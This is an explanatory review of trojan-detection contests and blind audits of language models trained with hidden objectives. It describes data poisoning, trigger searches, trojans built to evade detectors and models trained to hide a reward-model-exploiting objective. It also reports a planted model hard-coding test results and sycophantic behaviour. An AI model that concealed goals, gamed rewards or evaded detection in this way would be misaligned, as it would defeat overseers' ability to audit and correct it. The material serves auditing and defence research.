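The strongest evidence of open naming comes from a method that doesn't examine the model's internals. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent a classifier and the name of an object, such as "vase". The agent generates and edits images, observes how the classifier's score changes, and proposes a cue that the classifier may rely on. It then tests the cue on new images of the object with and without it, and starts again if the two sets' scores are too close. Most runs ended after two to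 four rounds.

The agent was tested on 130 models with 18 types of reliance. When the reliance was strong, a language-model judge given the true description chose the agent's answer over each rival method's about 60% of the time. That is a modest advantage, and it doesn't show how often the agent's answer was correct. A smaller test with two cues per model is more informative. The agent named both cues in four of the five models that required both together, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. Without the self-check, it never found both.

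Li and colleagues also report previously undocumented cues in widely used models. CLIP, which matches images to text, favoured traditional laboratories when recognizing scientists, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These models had no answer key, but their scores changed as the descriptions predicted.

The 130 test models are less natural because the researchers built each from an object detector and a separate attribute detector that lowered the score when the cue was missing, so no network learned to rely on the cue in training. Every model also had a cue, so the benchmark didn't measure false alarms. Still, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have far surpassed, and it used only the test models' inputs and outputs. An interpretability tool would have to beat this agent running on a current model to deserve credit for naming a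 cue.

### From a cue to a goal

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try their tools on models that are guaranteed to use a known feature. This lesson also applies to agents, so someone auditing a maze agent could first try their tools on an agent trained to seek a known location.

Identifying an agent's goal takes more than finding a cue that affects its decisions. A classifier makes one decision per image, so pasting in a tag and checking whether the label changes is nearly a complete test. An agent makes hundreds of decisions, and a wall may affect many of them because the agent has to jump over it, not because the agent is trying to reach it. To tell which, an auditor has to follow whole runs and see where the agent ends up when the usual route is blocked or the wall is moved.

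The search by Li and colleagues could transfer better to game-playing agents, with a level editor replacing the image generator. But their search had a single score to raise or lower, and a game-playing agent has no equivalent output that measures progress towards its own goal. The obvious substitute is the critic's estimate of future reward, but in CoinRun the critic and the part of the network that chose the actions had learned different proxies.

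## Trojan detection competitions

A trojan, or backdoor, is a response that someone has deliberately trained a network to give only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph a bullfrog whenever it contains a smiley-face sticker, but label other photographs normally. Attackers usually plant trojans by data poisoning, which means adding the trigger to a small share of the training examples and giving those examples the wrong label. Ordinary tests don't reveal the trojan because their images don't contain the sticker.

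The organizers of a trojan contest know what they planted, so they can keep a sealed answer key. But people use "trojan detection" for three different tasks:

- **Detection:** saying whether a network has a trojan.
- **Target identification:** saying what the trojan makes the network do, such as answer "bullfrog".
- **Trigger reconstruction:** saying what sets it off, such as the sticker.

An agent's designers would learn from a correct yes-or-no answer only that something was wrong with the agent. Naming a proxy goal is closer to identifying a trojan's target and trigger.

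### The 2022 challenge

A contest at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, scored the three tasks separately. The organizers, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023), trained thousands of small image classifiers to recognize handwritten digits, everyday objects or traffic signs. Some trojans responded to a rectangular patch of random pixels, and others to a random pattern blended into the whole image. To make the trojans harder to detect, they trained them into clean networks and penalized differences from clean networks.

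In the detection track, contestants received 1,000 networks labelled clean or trojaned and had to classify other, unlabelled networks. Half of all the networks had trojans. In the target and trigger tracks, every network had a trojan, and contestants received 500 solved examples.

| Track | What contestants had to provide | Best entry | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the network has a trojan | 99.98% | 73.7% |
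| Target label prediction | The label that the trojan produces | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Trigger synthesis | The position and shape of the patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |

The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The target score is accuracy. The trigger score is the area the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover. A predicted patch of the right size would score 28.4% if it were slightly more than half its width to one side of the true patch.

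One team, HRI, won both the target and the trigger tracks. It almost always identified the label a trojan produced, but its estimate of the patch's location was often far off. Contestants didn't have to reproduce the pattern inside the patch, which was random and couldn't have been described in words. The trigger track also drew the least interest, with five teams compared to 18 in the detection track, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which reports on a later European Space Agency contest about identifying triggers.

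Contestants in the detection track didn't know which networks had a trojan, so they were at level 3 on the blinding scale for whether a trojan existed. But the labelled examples showed them what kinds of trojan to expect, which is level 1 knowledge. The other two tracks were at level 1.

In another track, contestants trained trojans to evade the organizers' detectors. Against the best entries, the most successful detector scored about 50%, compared with 94.1% against standard trojans. Some of this drop came from a flaw in the scoring rule, which gave contestants a reason to push two of the detectors below 50%. Reversing those detectors' answers would then have revealed the trojans. In a final round, contestants tried to detect trojans made with one of the winning methods. Existing detectors scored at most 60.3%, but two teams scored 100%, so a trojan that evades every known detector may still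 be easy for a new one to detect.

### How to win without naming anything

The team that won the detection track, Exness, calculated simple summary statistics for the weights in each layer and trained simple regression models on them. This worked well on the digit and object classifiers. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier to models from the 2022 challenge and from TrojAI, a US government research programme. In its basic form, such a classifier gives a network with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ the score

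$$s(\theta)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\theta_j,$$

where the numbers $w_j$ and $b$ come from training on networks already labelled as clean or trojaned. If the score is above some threshold, the answer is "trojaned". The calculation never runs the network on an image, and nothing in it corresponds to a trigger or a target label. The same high score could come from a network that calls stickers bullfrogs or from one that calls forks cicadas.

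The method works with any consistent difference between the two groups of networks, even if that difference isn't the trojan itself. Since the organizers made trojaned networks by training clean ones further, a classifier might have picked up traces of the extra training. The penalties should have reduced such traces, but Mazeika and colleagues infer from the winning scores that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

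A score from a contest in which half the networks have trojans can also overstate how useful a detector would be where trojans are rarer. Suppose a detector catches 99% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In the contest, 99% of its alarms would be correct. In a public library where one model in 1,000 has a trojan, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm that comes with a named trigger is much more useful, because anyone can test whether the trigger works.

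### Trigger reconstruction as optimization

Many contestants looked for triggers by working backwards from the output. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any image. If one label needs an unusually small patch, that label is probably the trojan's target. The search can return any small patch that works, and a network may respond to several. This helps explain how HRI, which used a similar search as part of its approach, could identify the label but misplace the patch.

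In a language model, the trigger is a string of text, and the trojan makes the model continue it with a particular target text. If the target consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the search looks for a string $x$ that makes the target as probable as possible:

$$\max_x\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

A program can improve an image patch gradually by changing its pixels in tiny amounts, but it can only change text by replacing whole tokens. The most successful searches therefore start with an arbitrary string, use gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help, try some of them, keep the best and repeat.

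Any string that produces the target scores well on this objective, whether or not somebody planted it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. If, for illustration, one in $10^{30}$ of them happened to produce a given target, there would be $10^{17}$ accidental triggers, and a search that picked at random among the strings that work would have almost no chance of finding a planted one.

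### One thousand triggers in a language model

NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced a second challenge, in which contestants had to find the triggers of trojans in a language model. The organizers used two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target texts.

Contestants received far more help than an auditor could expect. They knew all 100 target texts and all ten triggers for 20 of them, so they had to find only the other 800 triggers. They therefore did not have to detect trojans or identify the targets, despite the competition's name. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that contestants also had the model's weights from before the trojans were planted.

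The organizers averaged two scores. One, which can be called elicitation, measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a contestant's trigger. The other, recall, measured how closely the contestant's triggers matched the planted ones. If $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ are the planted triggers for one target and $g$ stands for any of the contestant's guesses, the recall for that target is

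$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\,\max_{g}\ \text{BLEU}(g,p_j),$$

where BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. Each planted trigger is compared with the closest guess.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 for elicitation and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the revealed triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because they share a few words with the planted triggers by accident. Three baseline searches scored lower, at 0.105 to 0.131. Another search scored 0.358 for elicitation but only 0.077 for recall. Contestants could produce the target texts almost at will but had learned essentially nothing about which triggers the organizers had used.

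The ranking obscured this failure because it averaged recall with elicitation. The winners averaged 0.577, but an entry with perfect elicitation and no recall would have scored 0.5. Someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the winners had solved slightly more than half the problem.

Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, investigated why their search didn't find the planted triggers. They started it from known planted triggers and checked whether changing a token could make the target even more probable. About 33% of the planted triggers in the final model were local optima, meaning that no such change helped. The search moved from the other two-thirds to different strings, so even if it had reached a planted trigger by luck, it would usually have left it. In an earlier practice model, only 5.5% were local optima.

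The organizers had made the task harder by training the final model to resist standard searches. Straznickas and colleagues reported that, as a side effect, this training defeated their attempts to work out from the model's internals what had been done to it. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives meant to single out the planted triggers, but none succeeded. Searches that started from a known trigger for an unrelated target were often much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps. This finding might eventually help, because it suggests that the trojans may share some internal structure, although nobody in the contest worked out what it was.

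Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a verification stage after the search. They vary the candidate trigger and the surrounding prompt, and use the model's responses to separate planted triggers from other strings that produce the same output. They describe their results on models from TrojAI and elsewhere as promising. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall grows with model size, but this hypothesis still needs testing on larger models.

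### TrojAI's hidden test models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. Its contest rounds began with image classifiers and later covered language tasks, malware analysis, reinforcement-learning agents and language models. In most rounds, teams wrote software that estimated whether a model had a trojan, and evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen, including some with new kinds of trigger. The test sets also included clean models, so these were level 3 tests, although the teams had example models to learn from.

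The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, much as the winners of the 2022 detection track did. It was fast and worked best on small models when a team had similar models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a trojan became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the programme's name for searching backwards from an output, needed more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, particularly as the models grew. The small size of the networks therefore probably contributed to the nearly perfect scores of 2022.

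Detectors also tended to overfit to peculiarities of the example models. They generally still worked when the architecture or source of data changed, but were very sensitive to how long and how fast a model had been trained, how accurate it was, and what its triggers looked like. A method that worked on images often failed on language without substantial changes.

Some false alarms came from shortcuts that clean models had learned from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts could behave like trojans, and Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. A detector that flagged one lost marks because nobody had planted it, even though the detector might have found a real weakness. An auditor looking for a learned proxy would want to find this kind of unplanted fault.

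The programme also tried interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders showed potential but had trouble isolating a trojan's features without more supervision. Linear probes detected trojan behaviour in language models effectively, often best in the early to middle layers, but only where researchers could already label the behaviour. Reese and colleagues say future research needs methods that present their findings in a form people can interpret, which suggests that many existing detectors reported whether a model had a trojan without much explanation.

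### Recognizing a trigger in a picture

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether interpretability tools could help people identify triggers that have a meaning. The researchers planted 12 trojans in a network trained on ImageNet. Four responded to a patch, such as a clownfish sticker; four to a style, such as a jellybean texture applied to the photograph; and four to an object that was naturally in the photograph, such as a fork. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

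The researchers then applied nine tools that create or select images to provoke a particular response, and kept the ten best images from each tool for each trojan. They showed these to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. They scored highest when they saw the images from all the tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool helped with the style trojans. Images designed to activate neurons inside the network were less useful than images designed to activate the output for the target label, apparently because many of the inner neurons had little to do with the trojan.

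This was easier than naming an unknown trigger, because the right answer was among the options and the researchers who made the images already knew each trojan's target label. They also tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector.

### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four secret trojans, which became part of a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked contestants to name the triggers using any method. Contestants knew that each trigger was an object naturally present in a photograph, and they knew which label it produced. This was a level 1 test, but contestants had to come up with the answers themselves.

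| Entry | Spoon (labelled lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

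Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries named all four triggers. The triggers weren't especially strong. A chair in the photograph produced the label "coho salmon" only 17.6% of the time, yet four of the five entries named it. The potted plant worked 40% of the time, but only three entries named it. Four trojans in one network are a small sample, but this is the clearest success among the trojan contests at naming an unknown trigger.

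*TextCAVs* (2024) describes the method behind one of the two perfect entries. It turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction $v_c$ in the network's activation space, using CLIP, the model that matches images to text. It then measures how strongly a small push in that direction would raise the network's score $z$ for a chosen label:

$$S_c=\nabla_a z\cdot v_c,$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. In the automated version, the program does this for a long list of words, in both the trojaned network and a clean one, and reports the words whose scores differ most. A person can also suggest words and test them one at a time. The other perfect entry, RFLA-Gen2, generated patches that fooled the network and likewise compared the trojaned network's predictions with those of a clean one.

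All five entries used the network's internals in some way, so the contest doesn't show whether access to the internals was necessary. A contestant could have run the network on a large collection of photographs, picked out those it labeled as lawn mowers, and looked for a common object in the ones without a lawn mower. If spoons produced that label about a quarter of the time, this might well have worked. The published results don't compare the entries with a method like this.

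In a separate part of the contest, RFLA-Gen2 beat the 49% record on the original 12 trojans, but the style trojans remained difficult for every entry. In their 2024 report, Casper and colleagues call trojans "a basic sanity check" for interpretability tools, because real faults don't always resemble trojans.

### Do the results carry over to proxy goals?

Researchers might reasonably use trojans as a substitute for proxy goals, because ordinary tests miss both and organizers can plant as many trojans as they need. This works only if a tool that uncovers trojans would also uncover proxy goals, which depends on whether the tool relies on something that only trojans have.

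Ordinary tests miss trojans and proxies for nearly opposite reasons. In the benchmark by Casper and colleagues, each patch trigger appeared in one of every 3,000 training images, and a user might never encounter it. A CoinRun agent that has learned to move right does so on every training level. An auditor looking for a trojan therefore lacks the right input, while one looking for a proxy has plenty of inputs on which it is active but can't separate it from the intended goal. A trigger search also starts from a wrong output, such as "bullfrog" for a picture of a wallet, but an agent with a proxy goal gives no wrong output on its training levels. The auditor would first have to find levels on which the agent does badly, perhaps with the adversarial search that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied.

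Organizers who plant a trojan also have a clean network for comparison, and both perfect entries at SaTML used methods that can exploit such a network. Retraining a CoinRun agent wouldn't give an auditor a clean version, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across ten random seeds. Weight classifiers need many labelled networks, and a researcher can't label agents by their proxy without already knowing what it is. A classifier could instead learn from known proxies in other environments, but TrojAI's detectors were sensitive to small changes in training, so it is doubtful that this would transfer.

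Natural trojans are the best evidence to the contrary, because they set off detectors built for planted trojans even though nobody planted them. Some of these methods could therefore plausibly respond to a shortcut that an image classifier has learned, such as a hospital tag. The inference is weaker for agents, because a trojan usually has one response while a goal shows up over many moves. In the maze, a search for inputs that make the mouse go up would mostly return mazes with an open path going up.

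It isn't clear whether planted trojans or ordinary faults are easier to find. Casper and colleagues point out that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, which may make trojans easier to find. But an attacker may deliberately hide a trojan, and Straznickas and colleagues note that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a sufficiently skilled attacker might make it impossible to find. Nobody is trying to hide a proxy goal that arises by accident. A goal that is active throughout training should also leave more evidence in the activations than a trigger the network has rarely seen. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial example gives this some support, because the features that sparse autoencoders recovered were mostly common ones.

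The 2023 contest is the closest parallel to naming a proxy. Contestants found strings that fully accounted for the output they were trying to explain but were not the triggers the organizers had planted. A defender who blocked only those strings would leave the planted triggers working. Similarly, an auditor could name a goal that accounts for everything an agent does in training and still predict the wrong behaviour after the shift. The contestants learned of their mistake only because the organizers had kept a list of the planted triggers.

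## Blind audits of language models with planted objectives

Contestants in trojan contests try to find what triggers a single response. A planted objective in a language model is closer to a goal than a trojan is, because it can affect answers on unrelated subjects. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a blind audit of a model with such an objective. A group at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained the model, and four teams who knew nothing about the training then tried to identify the objective.

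### An objective built from 52 invented biases

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. Marks and colleagues made up 52 biases that reward models might have. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and mark down health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers had a language model write articles, abstracts and memos that treated the biases as real findings from an Oxford study, then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents.

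They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. It began to exploit the other five too, which would not be expected if it had only learned 47 separate habits. In a version that never saw the invented documents, the rate of exploiting those five rose only from 17% to 20%.

In another check, the researchers put a news article about a new bias into the prompt and asked a question about a different article. The model was more likely to adopt the behaviour if the news article attributed the preference to reward models than to a group such as mathematicians. This evidence is a bit weaker, because the version without the documents showed some of the same effect. Like the passable wall in CoinRun, both checks distinguish between "it does these 47 things" and "it does whatever it believes reward models rate highly", which fit the training equally well. The answer key contained the second,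 broader description.

The planted objective resembles a proxy goal, since the designers of a chatbot want helpful answers and this model pursues the score instead. But the simulated reward in this experiment did favour the odd behaviours, whereas the agent in CoinRun learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

At first the model sometimes revealed what it was doing, which would have made the audit too easy. Marks and colleagues therefore trained it to keep the objective hidden, partly by adding such admissions to the behaviors that reward models supposedly score low and partly by training it on questions meant to draw the objective out.

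### What the auditors knew

The red team, which trained the model, worked behind an information barrier. Three auditing teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of general text. About 450 of those sequences, or one in 10,000, came from the invented documents. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send messages to the model.

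The instructions welcomed the auditors to a fictional company and asked them to investigate "concerning model behaviors". They also said that the organizers believed they knew the right answers because of how they had designed the "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault. This puts the game at level 2 on the blinding scale. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, describes a hypothetical auditor who knows only that something is wrong with the model.

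The instructions narrowed the search further, because the auditors learned at the outset that they would have to explain one odd behaviour and list others with the same root cause. In a later phase, the organizers would reveal the behaviour, a habit of ending poems with a stanza about writing the poem. The three teams with data had essentially solved the problem before they needed this clue.

According to the instructions, each related behaviour on a team's list would earn one point and each unrelated one would lose a point. If a guess is right with probability $p$, its expected value is

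$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

so a guess is worth including only if it is more likely right than wrong. This discourages long speculative lists. To succeed overall, a team had to name the exploitation of reward-model biases as the cause and identify more than 90% of the biases. The list was easy to complete once a team knew the cause, because the model would recite all 52 biases if someone asked about the fictional Oxford study.

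The red team graded the reports and presumably knew which tools each team had. The answer was so specific that this probably mattered little.

### How three teams found the objective

The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about reward-model biases. Elapsed hours count time when at least one team member was working.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours | Result |
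|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs allowed | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs allowed | 11 | 31 | Found |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Found |
| 4 | Messages only | More than 14 | More than 70 | Not found |

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, a phrase taken from the organizers' instructions. After looking through almost 200 of the features that sentence activated, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents.

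Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly added something irrelevant, such as a film recommendation, and examined similar features. Through one of these, they found training examples containing private notes that the organizers had meant to remove. The team used the format of these examples to get the model to reveal more of its behaviours, then wrote a prompt listing what they had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward-model biases.

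Team 3 searched the data for two fictional people whose names it had noticed. One name also appeared in an invented document, apparently because the model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names. Marks and colleagues consider this overlap an accident of the set-up. But the team had also collected hundreds of answers whose openings it had written for the model, and had noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study in them. It was about to search for those terms, which would have led it to the same documents.

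Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. They came close at times, noticing for instance that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the data, they couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to perform each odd behaviour.

Team 3 had the model's weights but in practice only sent it messages, as Team 4 did, so the comparison suggests that access to training data mattered more than access to the model's internals. The evidence is thin because only Team 4 failed, and it also came from outside the company. If one of the four teams had failed by chance, it would have been Team 4 a quarter of the time.

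The difference between Teams 1 and 2 is also weak evidence about their methods. The organizers had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member in New York solved the problem before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. The organizers then put that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution on one team, and everyone else on the other. People with the same tools took between 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours, so luck and individual choices must have played a large part.

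### A plain search of the training data

Marks and colleagues first took Team 1's result to mean that the SAE had revealed something the model knew but wouldn't disclose. They later tried semantic search, which ranks documents by their similarity in meaning to a query. A small, separate language model turns the query and each document into vectors $q$ and $d$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

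$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The highest-ranked invented document came 20th among the millions of sequences when the query was Team 1's sentence, and first when it was Team 2's list of behaviours. Even a search for the words "AI model" worked, because half of the matching documents were invented.

The search never uses the audited model, so it can't reveal what the model has learned. It succeeds because the query and the invented documents are both about AI systems misbehaving, and the SAE feature may have responded to the same resemblance. This undermines Team 1's success as evidence for interpretability, much as a model's own admissions can undermine evidence for an internal tool.

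SAEs still did better in some cases. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe, Anthropic explains, searching the data for that recipe only returns more recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some about reward-model biases. One of these features also ranked 18th out of a million when the model added gold's atomic number to an answer about wedding rings. The researchers could also test features causally, and turning the reward-model features up or down changed the model's use of chocolate. Ranking features by the size of such effects was harder, because it required some non-obvious settings and the effects often had the wrong sign.

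Marks and colleagues warn that this follow-up was not blind, so in places they had to guess whether an auditor would have thought of a query that worked. Knowing the answer also influenced their choice of SAE. After the game, they switched to one trained only on the general text because it had better features for reward-model biases. They also reported that two such features were active on over 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, but they thought to check those markers only after seeing one of the features active there.

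In the follow-up, 2.4% of the texts the model wrote from an empty prompt revealed information about the biases. Team 3 had tried the same technique during the game and got a few long texts that briefly mentioned the biases, but nobody noticed the mentions. Researchers who knew the answer could recognize the relevant lines immediately.

Methods that need no query did less well. When the researchers sorted the training data into 1,000 groups and had a language model name them, one name described research on biases in reward models, but with 200 groups none did. They judged that clustering wouldn't solve the audit by itself. They concluded that interpretability could in principle be valuable for audits, but they would need more blind experiments to be confident. That seems right, since the only blind evidence for SAEs comes from two teams that began as one and could have found the same documents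 with a search engine.

### A public copy of the model

Later that year, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, using the same invented documents. Like the original, their version exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, but it hid its objective better. Marks and colleagues had found that the original revealed the biases in 11.4% of samples when it continued text about the assistant, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the model was trained not to confess.

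In an SAE made for the original Llama model, one of the 20 features most active on the assistant's marker responded when the model exploited various biases, such as by quoting a country's population or recommending films. It also responded to the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether this feature would have helped an auditor, because they didn't run an auditing game. An auditor might well have overlooked it, because in the original model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers could recognize the pattern because they knew the list of biases.

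### AuditBench and its automated auditors

People who have learned the answer can't repeat an audit blind. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore had AI agents, instead of human teams, audit the model from the 2025 game. An agent can start every run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give it different tools and compare its success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach in AuditBench, released in February 2026.

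Its 56 models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching the model to conceal them. The planting used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. The concealment training either had the model imitate unrevealing answers or used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalizes revealing ones.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to identify a planted behaviour, so these were level 2 tests. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, of which one had to be right. Each set of tools got 16 runs on every model, for a total of 896.

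| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| An alternative sampling technique that it had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded answer completion | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text continuation | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The sampling techniques make the model finish an answer that someone else has begun, write the user's next message, or continue a piece of plain text, instead of writing an ordinary reply. In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes a varied set of inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The same techniques gave no benefit when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

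White-box tools, which use the model's internals, gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned to conceal it by imitation, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, they changed it by less than one point. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document models and 3.8 for conversation models. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model, and steering towards honesty made results worse overall. The best black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs, beat every white-box tool even where white-box tools helped most.

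Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one success for SAEs, on a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded text continuation. Since text continuation doesn't use the model's internals, the example doesn't show that the agent needed access to them. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools, a process that included checking whether a tool's output pointed to the known behaviour. The result therefore isn't an entirely fair test of how an SAE would perform on an unfamiliar model.

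All 56 models had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of the behaviours against the original Llama model, but the set of models to audit contained no clean control. AuditBench therefore measures how often an agent finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. This matters because honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which agents then spent their time investigating.

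### Evidence that the agent did not use

Tools in AuditBench often produced relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. One of the three reasons Sheshadri and colleagues give is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text continuation, the agent never tried it.

A tool can also distract agents from better strategies. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Agents with chat alone found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with Petri found it in only 37. Petri did help agents find a tendency to agree with users' mistakes, raising successes from 17 to 41.

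The third reason is closest to the difficulty of naming a proxy goal. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE surfaced features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, yet agents called it sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than choosing the right one from a large space.

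The size of the gap probably depends on the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less for more capable models. AuditBench measures how well a tool works with an auditor, so a tool that failed there might still be useful to a better auditor.

### An auditor that could answer "none"

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (October 2026) allowed their auditor to report that it had found nothing. They used the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from documents. With one of these models as the teacher, they trained an ordinary copy of Llama, the student, to imitate the teacher's answers to everyday prompts, a process called distillation. They hoped the student would pick up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it.

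When asked directly about hidden goals, the teachers that had learned concealment by imitation confessed in 22% of answers on average. Their students reached 65% at their best point in training. Removing every training example that visibly showed the behaviour made no significant difference, so the students seem to have picked it up from less obvious patterns in the teachers' answers.

Prasanna and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers from a model and asked it to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. It received no list of candidates, and its training data predated AuditBench, so it had not seen the published quirks in training. It identified at least the topic of the quirk in 78% of attempts for the students and 38% for the original models. The gap shrank when the auditor received more answers.

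The option to answer "none" makes this a level 3 test from the auditor's point of view, but both percentages count only models that had a quirk. In a separate check on confessions, the researchers distilled a teacher with no quirk. For 12 of the 14 quirks, at most 1.5% of the student's answers resembled a confession. For the other two, up to 16.5% did, because a model pressed to name a goal often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. An auditor who reads only a few answers could easily mistake an invented goal for a hidden objective, so audits need control models without a quirk even if the auditor may answer "none".

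This was a black-box audit, since the auditor saw only the model's answers. Its results also depended on how the original model was trained. Students gained much less from teachers trained with KTO, which confessed in at most 1% of answers. The researchers suspect that these teachers had lost much of their ability to describe their own behaviour.

### The same quirk, trained in different ways

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. Some of this variation could be due to how strongly each model showed its planted behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out that explanation in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a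 habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations.

They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also had a language model look for the quirk in ordinary outputs, and the main results exclude a group of models whose outputs revealed it. The remaining differences should therefore mostly reflect how easily each tool could extract the quirk from the model's internals.

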